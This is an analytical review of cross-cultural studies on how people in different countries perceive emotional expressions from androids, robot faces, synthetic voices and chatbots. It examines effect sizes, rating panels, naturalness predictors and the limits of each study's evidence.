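A robot or avatar can make exactly the same expression for every viewer, so researchers can show it to people in several countries without worrying that some actors posed more clearly than others. If the answers differ, the cause must be the viewers or how researchers tested them. Raters in different countries have agreed about many artificial expressions and disagreed sharply about a few, but simply counting successes can miss some of the largest disagreements.

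### Nikola's 22 expressions

The most detailed recent comparison used Nikola, an android head that looks like a boy's. It has soft silicone skin and 35 air-driven actuators, 29 of which move the face. People had already recognised the six basic emotions on it. In *An android can show the facial expressions of complex emotions* (2025), Diel, Sato and colleagues tested 22 complex expressions, such as pride, awe, boredom and suspicion. They took the muscle movements for each expression from published research on human faces, then filmed one-second clips that began with Nikola's resting face and ended with the full expression.

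The researchers recruited 120 participants in Japan and 120 in Germany, who rated the clips online. The Germans rated only 21 expressions because the researchers decided not to show them a flirtatious expression on a child's face. Each clip had 22 scales from 0 to 100 below it, one for each emotion, with a short definition, so participants could report several emotions at once.

An expression passed the test if participants rated the intended emotion higher than the average of the others. For example, if a participant gave the awe clip 60 points for awe and an average of 20 for the other 21 emotions, the difference was 40 points. Diel and colleagues calculated this difference for every participant and tested whether the sample's average difference was reliably above zero. With 22 tests, one or two expressions could easily pass by luck, so they required a p-value below 0.0023 (0.05 divided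 by 22).

Fifteen expressions passed in each sample, but only 13 passed in both. Pride and bitterness passed only in Japan, while confusion and relief passed only in Germany. A developer who used raters in just one country would have reported 15 successes either way, but the choice of country would have changed which expressions the engineers reworked.

### Four disagreements

Effect sizes show more clearly how far the samples differed. The paper uses Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the intended emotion and the others, divided by how much that difference varied among participants. A d of zero means the intended emotion scored the same as the average of the others, and a negative d means it scored lower. The table includes the four expressions that passed in only one sample and the five with the largest gaps between samples, with pride in both groups.

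| Expression | Effect in Japan | Effect in Germany | Gap | Passed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for food | 0.10 | −1.31 | 1.41 | Neither |
| Awe | 0.46 | 1.38 | 0.92 | Both |
| Hatred | 1.53 | 0.71 | 0.82 | Both |
| Pride | 0.44 | −0.31 | 0.75 | Japan |
| Being appalled | 0.88 | 1.62 | 0.74 | Both |
| Confusion | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.54 | Germany |
| Bitterness | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.39 | Japan |
| Relief | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | Germany, as reported |

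Of the four expressions that passed in only one country, pride is the most convincing case of a real disagreement, because the effects point in opposite directions. The Japanese participants rated the clip highest for contentment, while the Germans rated it highest for suspicion. Nikola's pride combined a smile, tightened eyelids and a raised head, and the Germans may have taken the narrowed eyes for distrust. Nikola is only a head, so the clip lacked the posture that usually goes with pride.

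Passing in one sample and failing in the other doesn't prove that the samples differ, because the two results could be almost identical, with one just above the threshold and the other just below it. Showing a difference requires testing directly whether the effect differed between the samples, and Diel and colleagues report no such test. It would probably have found a difference for pride and confusion, where the gaps are wide, but this is less certain for bitterness.

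Even a proven difference between the samples might not come from culture. The Japanese participants came from CrowdWorks, a Japanese crowdwork site, and the Germans from Prolific. Americans from two platforms have disagreed about the same synthetic voices, so the platform could matter here too. The two groups presumably also read the emotion names in different languages, so translation could explain part of any difference.

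Relief is weak evidence that the two samples disagreed. Its effect was positive in both, and its reported failure in the Japanese sample may be a mistake in the paper. The Japanese test statistic was 3.24, above the paper's cut-off of 2.92, and a later table marks relief as a pass. The reported p-value of 0.007 would be a failure, but a statistic of 3.24 from 120 participants corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0008. If the statistic is right, 16 expressions passed in the Japanese sample, and 14 passed in both.

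### What a pass or a fail can hide

Four of the five largest gaps between the two countries' ratings are for expressions that passed in both or failed in both. Desire for food has the largest gap. Japanese participants rated it about as high as the average of the other emotions, and Germans rated it far lower. The expression failed in both countries, so a list of passes and failures would not show this difference.

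That gap may have been smaller than it looks. Before the analysis, Diel and colleagues removed ratings that lay far from the rest. If most Germans rated desire for food close to zero, the ratings from the few who did see it would have been removed as outliers. Both samples also gave the clip their highest rating for amusement, so an engineer would have had much the same problem to fix in either country.

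Differences between the countries on expressions that passed could matter more to a developer. Awe passed in both countries, but Germans rated awe highest of all 22 emotions for that clip, while it came fourth in Japan, where participants saw more amusement. For the hatred clip, hatred came first in Japan and third in Germany, where participants saw more scorn. If a developer used Nikola's hatred expression in Germany because it had passed, people might think the robot was sneering at them.

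An intended emotion can pass the test even when participants rate several other emotions higher, because the test compares its rating with an average. If a face looks unpleasant, participants give low ratings to amusement, contentment and relief, which lowers the average so much that almost any unpleasant emotion can exceed it. In Japan, for example, bitterness passed although it ranked seventh for the clip intended to show it.

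To address this problem, Diel and colleagues also checked which emotion was rated highest for each expression. The intended emotion came first in both samples for only three expressions: being appalled, sleepiness and suspicion. For another three (amusement, hesitation and pain), it came first in one sample and was statistically level with the top emotion in the other. Japanese and German raters therefore agreed fairly closely on 6 of the 21 expressions that both samples rated, far fewer than the 13 that passed in both.

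Nikola's expressions came from published lists of muscle movements rather than from Japanese or German faces, so neither panel clearly shared a culture with the expresser. The study therefore can't show whether people have an in-group advantage with android faces, as they sometimes do with human faces.

### KOBIAN-R's Japanese and Western faces

Another approach is to give one robot different expressions for different cultures. Trovato (2014), in *Development of culturally-adaptive non-verbal communication capabilities for humanoid robots*, did this with KOBIAN-R, a humanoid robot whose head has 24 independent movements. He wrote a program that turned a mixture of emotions, such as fear and surprise, into positions for the eyebrows, eyelids, mouth and neck. The first version relied on American and European research.

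Trovato showed people photographs of 12 expressions and asked them to choose one of six labels for each. The 25 Western participants were right 67.0% of the time, compared with 47.3% for 22 Asian participants and 43.9% for 26 Egyptians. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

The results varied by expression more than the averages show. Only two of the 26 Egyptians recognised apprehension, while more than half of the other participants did. But the Egyptians recognised rebuke and remorse about as well as everyone else. All ten Italians recognised awe, compared with 36% of the Asian participants. Nikola's awe was also clearer to Europeans than to Japanese participants, though the two robots have different faces and moved differently. Both designs drew on published research, and a follow-up could test whether that research describes a mainly Western idea of how awe looks.

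To make a Japanese version, Trovato asked a professional illustrator and three amateur cartoonists from Japan to draw the emotions. He wrote new rules for the program based on the features that differed from the Western set. Some of the drawn eyebrows had shapes that no human face can make, so he gave the robot a separate set of exaggerated eyebrow positions.

For each of eight expressions, participants then saw the two versions side by side and chose the more appropriate one or said they had no preference.

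| Participants | Preferred the Western version | No preference | Preferred the Japanese version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 Westerners | 57.4% | 9.9% | 32.7% |
| 28 Japanese | 41.4% | 15.5% | 43.1% |
| 13 from other Asian countries | 42.3% | 8.7% | 49.0% |
| 26 Egyptians | 55.9% | 13.5% | 30.5% |

*Cross-Cultural Perspectives on Emotion Expressive Humanoid Robotic Head* (2013), the journal article about this work, concludes that customising the expressions was effective. The table only partly supports this, because Westerners clearly preferred the Western version but the Japanese participants were almost evenly split. Trovato had also chosen the eight expressions because Japanese participants had recognised them poorly or because the Japanese artists drew them differently, which should have favoured the Japanese version.

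The new version did help with at least one expression. For incomprehension, 85% of the Japanese participants chose the Japanese face. This suggests that a developer should adapt and test expressions individually instead of switching the whole robot to a Japanese set. Participants knew which emotion they were choosing a face for, so their preferences can't show how many would have recognised it without the label.

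The Egyptians had recognised the Western-based expressions least often, yet they preferred them to the Japanese ones almost as strongly as Westerners did. Including a third group was useful because a developer who had tested only Westerners and Japanese might have assumed that anyone who struggled with the Western version needed the Japanese one. The Egyptians may need expressions based on Egyptian faces or drawings, which Trovato did not test.

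The groups differed most clearly over symbols from Japanese comics, such as a drop of sweat for anxiety and bulging veins for anger. Trovato added these symbols to photographs of the robot. Japanese participants preferred the face with the symbol 77.9% of the time, Egyptians 49.4% and Westerners 32.0%. At least half of the Westerners preferred the face with the symbol only when the symbol was red cheeks or tears. The other symbols, like emblems, have learned meanings, so a developer should check them with local raters.

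Trovato's groups were small, and people saw photographs instead of a moving robot. Such limits are common in this field. *Social robots on a global stage*, a review of research on culture and robots, warns that varied methods and low statistical power make it harder to develop culturally sensitive robots.

### Fear and context

A simpler face might avoid some cultural differences because it has fewer details to misread. *Geometric Simplification in Humanoid Robot Facial Design* (Tawaki, Kanaya and Yamamoto, 2026) describes faces with only two eyes and a mouth, all made from circles. The designers tilted and flattened the circles into 19 pairs of eyes and 7 mouths, giving 133 possible faces. Participants could assign each face to one of the six basic emotions or to a pleasant or unpleasant neutral state, or leave it unassigned.

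In an earlier experiment, university students in Denmark and Japan differed little on happy, angry, sad and neutral faces, but significantly on disgust, fear and surprise. Tawaki and colleagues summarise this experiment without giving the number of students or their scores, so readers can't tell how large any of these differences were.

They also ran new surveys with Japanese college and junior high school students, whose answers largely matched those of the first Japanese group. But in all three groups, too few people answered "fear" for any one face to link it with that emotion. Tawaki and colleagues point out that fear, anger and surprise have similar levels of arousal and unpleasantness, and that three moving circles may be too few to distinguish them. The difference between Danes and Japanese on fear could therefore be partly because none of the faces showed fear clearly.

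Fear was also the exception in two experiments reported in *The effects of culture and context on perceptions of robotic facial expressions* (Bennett and Šabanović, 2015), where 93 East Asian and Western participants did not differ significantly in how well they recognised a robot's other expressions. Fear had already proved difficult before the comparison between cultures, when Bennett and Šabanović (2014) added neck movements to a very simple robot face and participants identified every expression except fear 100% of the time.

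In the 2015 experiments, changes in context could override the difference between East Asian and Western participants, especially for fear. Bennett and Šabanović suggest that the right context might make "culture-neutral" robots possible. But with only 93 participants, the experiments could easily have missed moderate differences on the other emotions.

Participants identified KOBIAN-R's fearful face more often when they had context. When 42 participants saw the face alone, 45% called it fear and 52% called it sadness. When Trovato added the sentence "Oh no! It's too dangerous", 83% called it fear. The sentence itself suggests fear, so some participants may have relied on the words and ignored the face. Trovato did not report the figures separately by country.

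A chatbot's avatar usually speaks while it moves its face, so a silent clip may exaggerate users' misunderstandings. Raters could judge the avatar once without sound and once in a normal conversation. If two panels disagree only about the silent version, the developer may not need to change the face for users who can hear it, but the silent result would still matter for users who turn off the sound.

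### Faces built from viewers' expectations

Most of these robots began with a designer's idea of how an emotion looks. Rachael Jack and her colleagues (2012) instead started with what viewers expect, using a method described in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*. A computer randomly picked a few facial movements from a set of 42, such as a raised brow, a smile and parted lips. It also randomly varied how each movement developed over time, and combined them in a 1.25-second animation. Western and East Asian participants then sorted the animations into the six basic emotions.

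Most random combinations look odd, but over many trials they reveal which movements a viewer associates with each emotion. Suppose a woman answers "happy" for 15% of all the animations, but for 45% of those in which the lip corners rise. The extra 30 points suggest that she expects a happy face to have raised lip corners. If she answers "happy" for 15% of the animations with a wrinkled nose, that movement makes no difference to her answer. The researchers can make this comparison for every movement and combine the results into a model of the face she expects. Experiments of this kind typically need about 1,200 trials per participant, according to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (Gosetti and Jack, 2026). SIAs are socially interactive agents, such as robots and avatars.

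*Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* summarises the 2012 experiment with 15 European and 15 Chinese participants. The Europeans associated each emotion with its own set of movements, while the Chinese participants' sets were less consistent and overlapped. The mouth and lower face were more informative for the Europeans, and the eyes and upper face for the Chinese participants.

Bennett and Šabanović's robot experiments support only half of that last finding. Westerners were better than East Asians at judging emotion from the mouth alone, but East Asians were no better at judging it from the eyes and brows alone. The overlap among the Chinese participants' expressions may also be partly due to the six categories, since people who divide emotions differently could have clear expectations that don't fit any of the six.

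Jack's group later used the method with more than 60 emotions. According to Gosetti and Jack, four basic patterns underlie the expressions that Western Europeans and East Asians expect, and each culture adds its own "accents". For instance, both groups expect smiling and raised cheeks in a delighted face, but Westerners also expect raised eyebrows and an open mouth, while East Asians expect a calmer face. For rage, both groups expect a wrinkled nose and bared teeth, but Westerners also expect a scowl, and East Asians an open mouth.

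The group then replaced the standard expressions on a social robot's face with expressions taken from these models. East Asian participants recognised the new expressions significantly more often than the standard ones, and both East Asian and Western participants found them more human-like. Gosetti and Jack do not say how large these improvements were. The comparison also does not show how much of the benefit came from matching the viewers' culture, since expressions built from any group's expectations might look better than the standard set. To find out, researchers would need to show both sets of models to both groups.

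Even a face built from a culture's average expectations won't suit everyone in that culture. In an experiment described in the University of Glasgow's *Reading facial expressions may be partly subjective*, 60 Western and 60 East Asian participants sorted facial animations by emotion, and different people sometimes read different emotions in the same animation. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Even the Best Models for Reading Facial Expressions May Be Partly Subjective* reports that adding cultural accents to existing models of facial expressions made them better at predicting people's answers and reduced their Western bias. Even the best models still fell short of human judgement.

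An evaluator comparing panels from two countries should therefore also check how much people disagree within each panel. If half the Japanese raters see anger in an avatar's face and the other half see disgust, a version designed for Japanese users will still confuse many of them. The developer would do better to make the expression clearer for everyone before adapting it to each country.

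## Do listeners in different countries agree about a synthetic voice?

In Laukka and Elfenbein's meta-analysis, listeners recognised emotions in human voices more accurately when they shared the speaker's culture. Synthetic voices make it easier to study why, because an engineer can change one feature of a recording without changing the rest. So far, listeners in different countries have mostly agreed about which systems sound more natural, but they have agreed less about how natural a given voice sounds and how much emotion it carries.

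### Alexa in the United States and Germany

Gessinger, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Comparison of Gradient Emotion Perception*, played the same English recordings to 99 Americans and 111 Germans. An American woman and Amazon's Alexa had each spoken 15 emotionally neutral sentences. A program called DAVID made the recordings sound happier by raising the pitch and boosting the high frequencies. Listeners heard every sentence unaltered, at one third of the full happy setting and at two thirds. They rated each recording from 0 to 100 on two sliders, one running from negative to positive (valence) and the other from calm to excited (arousal).

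Both groups rated the woman's voice as more positive when the program made it happier, but neither group rated Alexa's voice as more positive when it was altered in the same way. The groups differed more in their ratings of excitement. In the researchers' statistical model, Americans rated the happiest version of the woman's voice 5.6 points more excited than the unaltered one, while Germans rated it only 1.9 points more excited. For Alexa, the increases were almost equal, at 3.5 points for Americans and 3.2 for Germans.

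The comparison between the two voices also depended on who was listening. Americans rated the unaltered woman and the unaltered Alexa as about equally excited, while Germans rated Alexa almost 5 points calmer than the woman on a 100-point scale. Amazon would therefore have got different answers from the two groups if it had asked whether Alexa sounded as lively as a person. However, the difference is small, and users might not notice it in a conversation.

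Germans also rated both voices about 5 points more positive than Americans did. They may have heard more warmth or just placed the slider further to the right. Such a difference in response style explains the excitement result less well, because the Germans gave lower excitement ratings to Alexa but not to the woman's unaltered voice. Emotion may also sound different in a second language. All the Germans spoke English, but none of the recordings were in German.

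### The same happiness in another language

In *Cross-linguistic Emotion Perception in Human and TTS Voices*, Gessinger, Cohn and colleagues (2023) then made the same changes to recordings of a German woman and the German version of Alexa, and played them to 89 other Germans. These listeners rated the German Alexa about 7 points more positive at the happiest setting than when unaltered. The earlier German listeners had given the American Alexa an increase of less than one point.

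The first experiment therefore doesn't show that people can't hear happiness in a synthetic voice. Gessinger and colleagues suspect the American Alexa was an unlucky choice, because the same change in pitch may be harder to notice in some voices than in others. The listeners' native language may matter too, since at the strongest setting excitement rose sharply for both German voices but for neither English one.

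*Algorithmic voice transformations reveal the phonological basis of language-familiarity effects* (Nakai, Rachman and colleagues, 2023) tested this in French and Japanese, with 20 French and 21 Japanese listeners who had never learned each other's language. The researchers used DAVID to make sentences sound happy, sad or afraid, with the same settings in both languages. In each trial, listeners heard a neutral recording followed by a second version, and said whether the second sounded happy, sad, afraid or identical to the first.

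The table gives their average accuracy for the three emotions in ordinary sentences. The scores look low because they include a penalty for overusing a label. Someone who answers "sad" every time is right about all the sad recordings but gets a low score for sadness, because most of their "sad" answers are wrong.

| | French sentences | Japanese sentences |
|---|---|---|
| French listeners | 24% | 14% |
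| Japanese listeners | 26% | 33% |

The two-by-two calculation gives an in-group advantage of about 8 points. Emotion dialects can't explain it, because the program expressed each emotion the same way in both languages. The advantage remained with these voices, although it had disappeared when Matsumoto sought the same kind of control by standardising the muscle movements in his photographs of faces.

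Both groups still did better in their own language when Nakai and colleagues played the sentences backwards, so understanding the words can't explain the advantage either. In a second experiment, new listeners tried to detect a sudden jump in pitch that had no emotional meaning, and again did better in their own language. People unfamiliar with a language's sounds may find it harder to tell which pitch changes belong to the words and which the speaker has added.

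An evaluator should therefore consider language separately from culture. A German panel may underrate the excitement in an American voice because Germans expect excited people to sound different, or because they notice less of the change in a voice speaking English. A German version of the voice would help only with the second problem.

### Tuning a voice by ear

In these experiments, the researchers decided how happiness should sound. In a study that appeared in August 2026, Zhou and colleagues instead let ten listeners from each of three cultures tune the voice themselves. The listeners had seven targets (angry, confused, sad, happy, disgusted, sleepy and neutral), with three sentences for each.

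The participants only picked the versions that sounded right. A program called an interactive genetic algorithm then worked out new settings of valence and arousal for the next batch:

new setting = weighted average of the chosen settings + random shift

Suppose a woman looking for a "sad" voice likes two versions, one with a valence of 0.30 and an arousal of 0.40, the other with 0.20 and 0.30. If the program weights them equally, they average 0.25 and 0.35. The program then moves each number up or down at random by up to 0.20, so that she also hears versions she might not have thought of. This limit falls by a tenth each round until it reaches 0.05, so later batches stay closer to what she has already chosen.

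Zhou and colleagues averaged the final settings for each culture. In a first test, new listeners compared their own culture's average with the American baseline. In a second, participants ranked versions with the Chinese, Indonesian and Japanese averages.

| Listeners | Preferred their own culture's average to the American baseline | Chose their own culture's average from the three |
|---|---|---|
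| Chinese | 64.8% | 65% |
| Indonesian | 69.8% | 70% |
| Japanese | 65.6% | 67% |

The first comparison is weaker evidence about culture than it seems, because software produced the baseline settings, while people who had listened to this particular voice chose the others. Perhaps anyone, including Americans, would prefer settings that a person had chosen by ear, but no Americans took part.

The second comparison avoids this problem because people had tuned all three versions. Someone with no preference would choose their own culture's version a third of the time, but each group chose it about twice as often. This is the study's best evidence that the groups wanted different emotional settings.

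The evidence is still weak. If the 15 new listeners in the first test were split evenly by country, each group had only five people, and one person could change a group's result by up to 20 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many people took part in the second test or give significance tests for any of the preferences.

Individual tuning did even better than cultural averages. When 15 of the original participants compared their own settings with the American baseline, they preferred their own 76% of the time. This suggests that people within each culture also differ, although these participants had more practice with the voice than the new listeners did. A company could let users adjust the emotion themselves instead of guessing their preferences from their nationality.

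The voice spoke only English, which could have affected the settings people chose. The Japanese participants wanted stronger expression for positive emotions, which Zhou and colleagues connect to a tendency towards restraint. Another possible reason is that happiness was harder for them to hear in English. In the experiment by Nakai and colleagues, listening in their native language helped people most with happiness, by about 12 points across the two groups, compared with about 7 for fear and 2 for sadness. Repeating the tuning experiment with a Japanese-speaking voice would help show which explanation is right.

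### A Japanese accent

Studies of synthetic speech that measure naturalness rather than emotion have used much larger panels. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested whether ratings change when raters share the speaker's background, comparing 160 native English speakers with 160 native Japanese speakers.

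The raters heard English sentences read by 20 Japanese learners and four Americans. Onda and colleagues cleaned up the background noise, then resynthesized each recording with three programs, BigVGAN, EnCodec and WORLD, which take speech apart and rebuild it. Resynthesis can add flaws but preserves most of the speaker's accent and rhythm, so the researchers could vary the quality of the processing without changing the accent much.

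Forty raters from each group were simply asked to rate how natural the speech sounded, from 1 to 5. The table shows their average scores.

| Processing | Japanese accent, English raters | Japanese accent, Japanese raters | American accent, English raters | American accent, Japanese raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resynthesis | 2.75 | 3.33 | 4.28 | 4.23 |
| BigVGAN | 2.71 | 3.24 | 4.05 | 4.16 |
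| EnCodec | 2.58 | 3.14 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| WORLD | 2.44 | 2.93 | 3.69 | 3.49 |

The Japanese raters scored the Japanese-accented speech about half a point higher than the English raters did. The two groups gave similar scores to the American speech, so the Japanese raters weren't just more generous overall. Onda and colleagues suggest that the Japanese raters found the accent more natural because they had heard it more often.

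Both groups ranked the four versions of the accented speech in the same order. They also agreed that WORLD was the worst for American speech, and the English raters' slight preference for EnCodec over BigVGAN was well within the margin of error. An engineer who only wanted to choose the best of the three programs could have used either panel.

The choice of panel matters much more if the engineer needs a minimum score. With a pass mark of 3.0, the accented speech from BigVGAN passes with Japanese raters and fails with English ones. Even the recordings of real people, without any resynthesis, fail with the English raters. An engineer who saw only the English scores might spend months trying to fix a problem that the software hadn't caused.

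### Asking about human-likeness

Some of the English raters may have taken "natural" to mean "like a native speaker", so Onda and colleagues asked other raters how human-like the speech sounded. The gap between American and Japanese-accented speech was smaller in their ratings. For the recordings without resynthesis, it fell from 1.53 to 1.06 points among English raters and from 0.90 to 0.35 among Japanese raters.

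Most of the improvement among English raters came from lower scores for the Americans, which fell from 4.28 to 3.95. Their scores for the accented speech rose only from 2.75 to 2.89, while the Japanese raters' scores for it rose from 3.33 to 3.65. A clearer question therefore helped both panels, but it didn't make the English panel equivalent to the Japanese one.

The question about human-likeness also produced the clearest differences between the programs. When Onda and colleagues instead asked how natural the speech sounded as non-native speech, Japanese raters gave all four versions of the accented recordings between 2.97 and 3.10. The raters may have concentrated on whether the accent was convincing and paid less attention to sound quality.

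Rankings are less reliable when the systems also differ in accent. When asked to rate human-likeness, Japanese raters gave the accented recordings without resynthesis 3.65 and the American recordings processed by the WORLD vocoder 3.39. English raters gave them 2.89 and 3.29, reversing the order. The margins of error overlap, so this isn't firm evidence of a reversal, but a developer comparing an accented voice with an American one can't assume that the two panels will rank them the same way.

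The experiment can't completely isolate the effect of culture. Onda and colleagues recruited the English speakers on Prolific and the Japanese speakers on Lancers, a Japanese crowdwork site, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the difference in platform alone would not easily explain why the groups disagreed so much more about the Japanese accent than about the American one.

A similar change of wording might help with emotional speech. If raters are asked "How natural is the sadness?", each has to decide what natural sadness is, and many will think of people from their own country. Asking "Could a person who was sad sound like this?" encourages them to consider a wider range of speakers. Onda and colleagues didn't test questions about emotion, so an evaluator would need to try both versions on a small panel first.

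### Rankings in larger tests

Ratings from earlier speech synthesis competitions also suggest that rankings of naturalness are more consistent than absolute scores. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) asked 304 Japanese listeners to rate English speech from 187 sources, including some recordings of natural speech. Most samples came from nine competitions between 2008 and 2020, so the researchers could compare the new ratings with the original ones.

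Cooper and Yamagishi measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the systems in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across the nine competitions. But the typical difference between a system's old and new average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.77 points on a five-point scale. They attribute these differences to context, because listeners judge a voice partly by comparison with the other voices in the test. The Japanese listeners' background may also have contributed.

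One of those competitions, the Voice Conversion Challenge 2020, was for software that makes one person's speech sound like another's. Its organisers (2020) had made a cleaner comparison by giving identical tests to 68 English and 206 Japanese listeners. They included the Japanese listeners because travellers might use such software to speak English in Japan, where most people hearing it would not be native speakers. Cooper and Yamagishi describe the correlation between the two groups' results as very strong.

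The two groups may still have listened for different things. *Predictions of Subjective Ratings and Spoofing Assessments of Voice Conversion Challenge 2020* (2020) compared the ratings with the number of words that speech-recognition software got wrong. The Japanese listeners' naturalness scores were less closely related to these errors than the English listeners' were. Native speakers may be quicker to notice a garbled word and mark the voice down for it.

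Agreement between listeners with different English accents is harder to judge. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, listeners rated speech from 24 systems. For recordings of Welsh speakers, the average rank correlation between groups of listeners was 0.52 for naturalness, compared with 0.90 for South African speakers. These averages are probably too high, because the researchers included only pairs of groups whose rankings were significantly correlated. The groups also differed greatly in size, with 19 Americans and one Scot.

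In the same data, an evaluator can easily mistake a difference between speakers for an effect of shared background. Listeners who had the same accent as the speaker rated naturalness at 3.62 on average, while other listeners rated it at 3.49. But most of the ratings from listeners with the same accent came from Americans listening to American speech. The researchers suspect that the systems were better at American speech, since their developers had trained most of them mainly on it. For the original human recordings, the difference was not statistically significant.

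All of these tests asked about naturalness or sound quality, and rankings by emotion may vary more between countries. In the Alexa experiment, Americans and Germans heard the same recordings but disagreed about whether the human voice sounded more excited than the synthetic one.

### Software that predicts ratings

Because listening tests are expensive, many developers use software that predicts a mean opinion score (MOS) from the recording. Developers train these MOS predictors on people's ratings, so a predictor can reproduce the preferences of the panel that supplied them, even though the software itself has no nationality or native language.

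Onda and colleagues found that UTMOS, one of the most widely used predictors, tended to give lower naturalness scores to Japanese speakers with stronger accents, even in recordings of real people. They then compared UTMOS and two other predictors, UTMOSv2 and SSL-MOS, with their own panels' ratings. The table shows the rank correlations for individual clips of Japanese-accented speech.

| Predictor | Naturalness, English raters | Naturalness, Japanese raters | Human-likeness, English raters | Human-likeness, Japanese raters |
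|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| SSL-MOS | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

All three predictors matched the Japanese raters better than the English ones, especially under the plain instruction. Training data may explain this for UTMOS. Its developers trained it on the ratings that Cooper and Yamagishi collected, so it learned to predict how Japanese listeners rate the naturalness of English speech. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation. Even if it is right, UTMOS wouldn't be a good substitute for a Japanese panel, since a correlation of 0.49 leaves a lot of disagreement about individual clips. Some of that disagreement is noise, because only four Japanese and four English raters judged each clip under each instruction.

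UTMOS predicts listeners' ratings much better for whole systems than for individual clips. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with listeners' naturalness ratings when averaged by system, and 0.65 clip by clip. Averaging over many clips removes much of the random error, but it can also hide a consistent penalty for a particular accent. A developer could rank the systems correctly without noticing that UTMOS scores were too low for every speaker from Osaka.

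The bias can also affect what users hear. Onda and colleagues point out that some developers use predictors to choose training recordings or to reward a model for producing speech that scores well. If the predictor scores accented speech lower, the developer may unintentionally discard those recordings or train the model to avoid the accent.

Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern about people who use synthetic speech as their own voice. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, they argue that naturalness predictors such as UTMOS carry over assumptions about typical speech and about listeners who don't know the speaker. They recommend asking the person who uses the voice, people who know them, and strangers. For an emotional display, the user could say what feeling she meant to express, and the other two groups could say what they heard. A naturalness predictor can't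 make that comparison because it has no information about what she meant.

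## Do people in different countries want the same warmth from a chatbot's text?

Written text can state an emotion outright, while a listener may have to guess whether a rising pitch means excitement or nerves. Few readers would mistake "I'm so sorry you're going through this" for anger, but they may disagree about whether a chatbot should write it to someone who has only asked how to cancel a train ticket. Researchers have found clear differences in how people in different countries rate chatbots, but much weaker evidence that they want different amounts of warmth.

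### What people should show and what they like to feel

Display rules can call for showing more emotion than a person feels, or less. *Cultural differences in the relations between expressive flexibility and life satisfaction* gives the examples of playing up joy at a friend's good news and holding back laughter when the boss makes a mistake. How much emotion to show depends on the relationship, and a chatbot has no obvious place among human relationships. A user who thinks of it as a bank clerk may expect reserve, while one who confides in it every evening may expect it to write like a friend. They could disagree about a warm reply even if they grew up with the same display rules.

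Cultures also differ in which pleasant feelings people value. According to *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), the psychologist Jeanne Tsai and her colleagues found that Western cultures favour excited states, such as enthusiasm, while East Asian cultures favour calm ones. When someone gets a new job, a chatbot could write "That's amazing, go and celebrate!" or "What good news. You can relax now." A rater who prefers the second message may give the first a low score for warmth. The developer might then think the message needs more enthusiasm and add exclamation marks, when the rater wanted fewer.

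Tsai's research concerns how people themselves want to feel. Someone who values calm might still enjoy an enthusiastic reply, so evaluators would have to test directly which replies people prefer.

### Closeness and pride

Two warm messages can also express different relationships. "I'm glad you told me" emphasises a bond between two people, while "You should be proud of yourself" emphasises one person's achievement. Psychologists call emotions "socially engaging" if they connect people and "socially disengaging" if they assert the self. The table gives examples from a 2006 study by Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa, as reproduced in *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*.

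| | Socially engaging | Socially disengaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Friendly feelings, respect, sympathy | Pride, superiority, self-esteem |
| Unpleasant | Guilt, shame, indebtedness | Anger, frustration, sulkiness |

Cristina Salvador and her colleagues used these categories in a survey of 598 European Americans, Mexicans and Chileans. Participants considered four everyday situations and rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions. Eight were social emotions, such as closeness to others, pride, guilt and anger. The other four were calm, happiness, unhappiness and elation.

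Overall, the Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while the European Americans did the opposite. But both groups expressed friendliness and closeness more than pride and self-esteem, with a larger difference among Latin Americans. Both also expressed anger and frustration more than guilt and shame, with a larger difference among European Americans.

Latin Americans gave higher ratings to both kinds of social emotion, which could partly reflect a habit of using high numbers. That habit wouldn't easily explain why they emphasized closeness more relative to pride, because each person rated both on the same scale.

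The University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023) reports that Latin Americans expressed pleasant, socially engaging emotions particularly when something bad had happened to someone else. In a second study, Salvador's team found that Japanese participants expressed pleasant emotions less than Colombians or European Americans did, but were more inclined to express guilt and shame. An evaluator who knew only that Japan and Latin America both have a reputation for valuing close social ties would have expected the two groups to answer alike.

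*Cultural regulation of emotion* offers an explanation for the American pattern. In European American settings, people think a good relationship strengthens each partner's individuality. Pride and anger help with this because they express a person's worth and independence. People in these settings value shame and guilt less.

These findings suggest what to test in chatbots, but they can't predict the results. Salvador and colleagues asked people how they would express their own emotions, but someone who is openly affectionate with friends may find affection from software absurd. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that language models failed to reproduce much of the survey's pattern. They warn that a chatbot that expresses too many engaging emotions could seem intrusive to users who expect more reserve, but they didn't test this by showing users the chatbots' answers.

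### Conversations in ten countries

In the largest experiments on this question, people talked to a chatbot themselves. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) began with 1,100 people in ten countries, 200 in the United States and 100 in each of the others. Between August and October 2024, each person chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday subjects, such as food. The researchers told everyone that it was a chatbot and instructed it not to claim a body or emotions. Participants then rated it on ten qualities, using five-point scales.

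Most participants saw human qualities in the chatbot. For example, 78% gave it one of the two highest ratings for empathy, and 75% did so for consciousness. On the scale from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike", the average rating was 3.98 across Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 across Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

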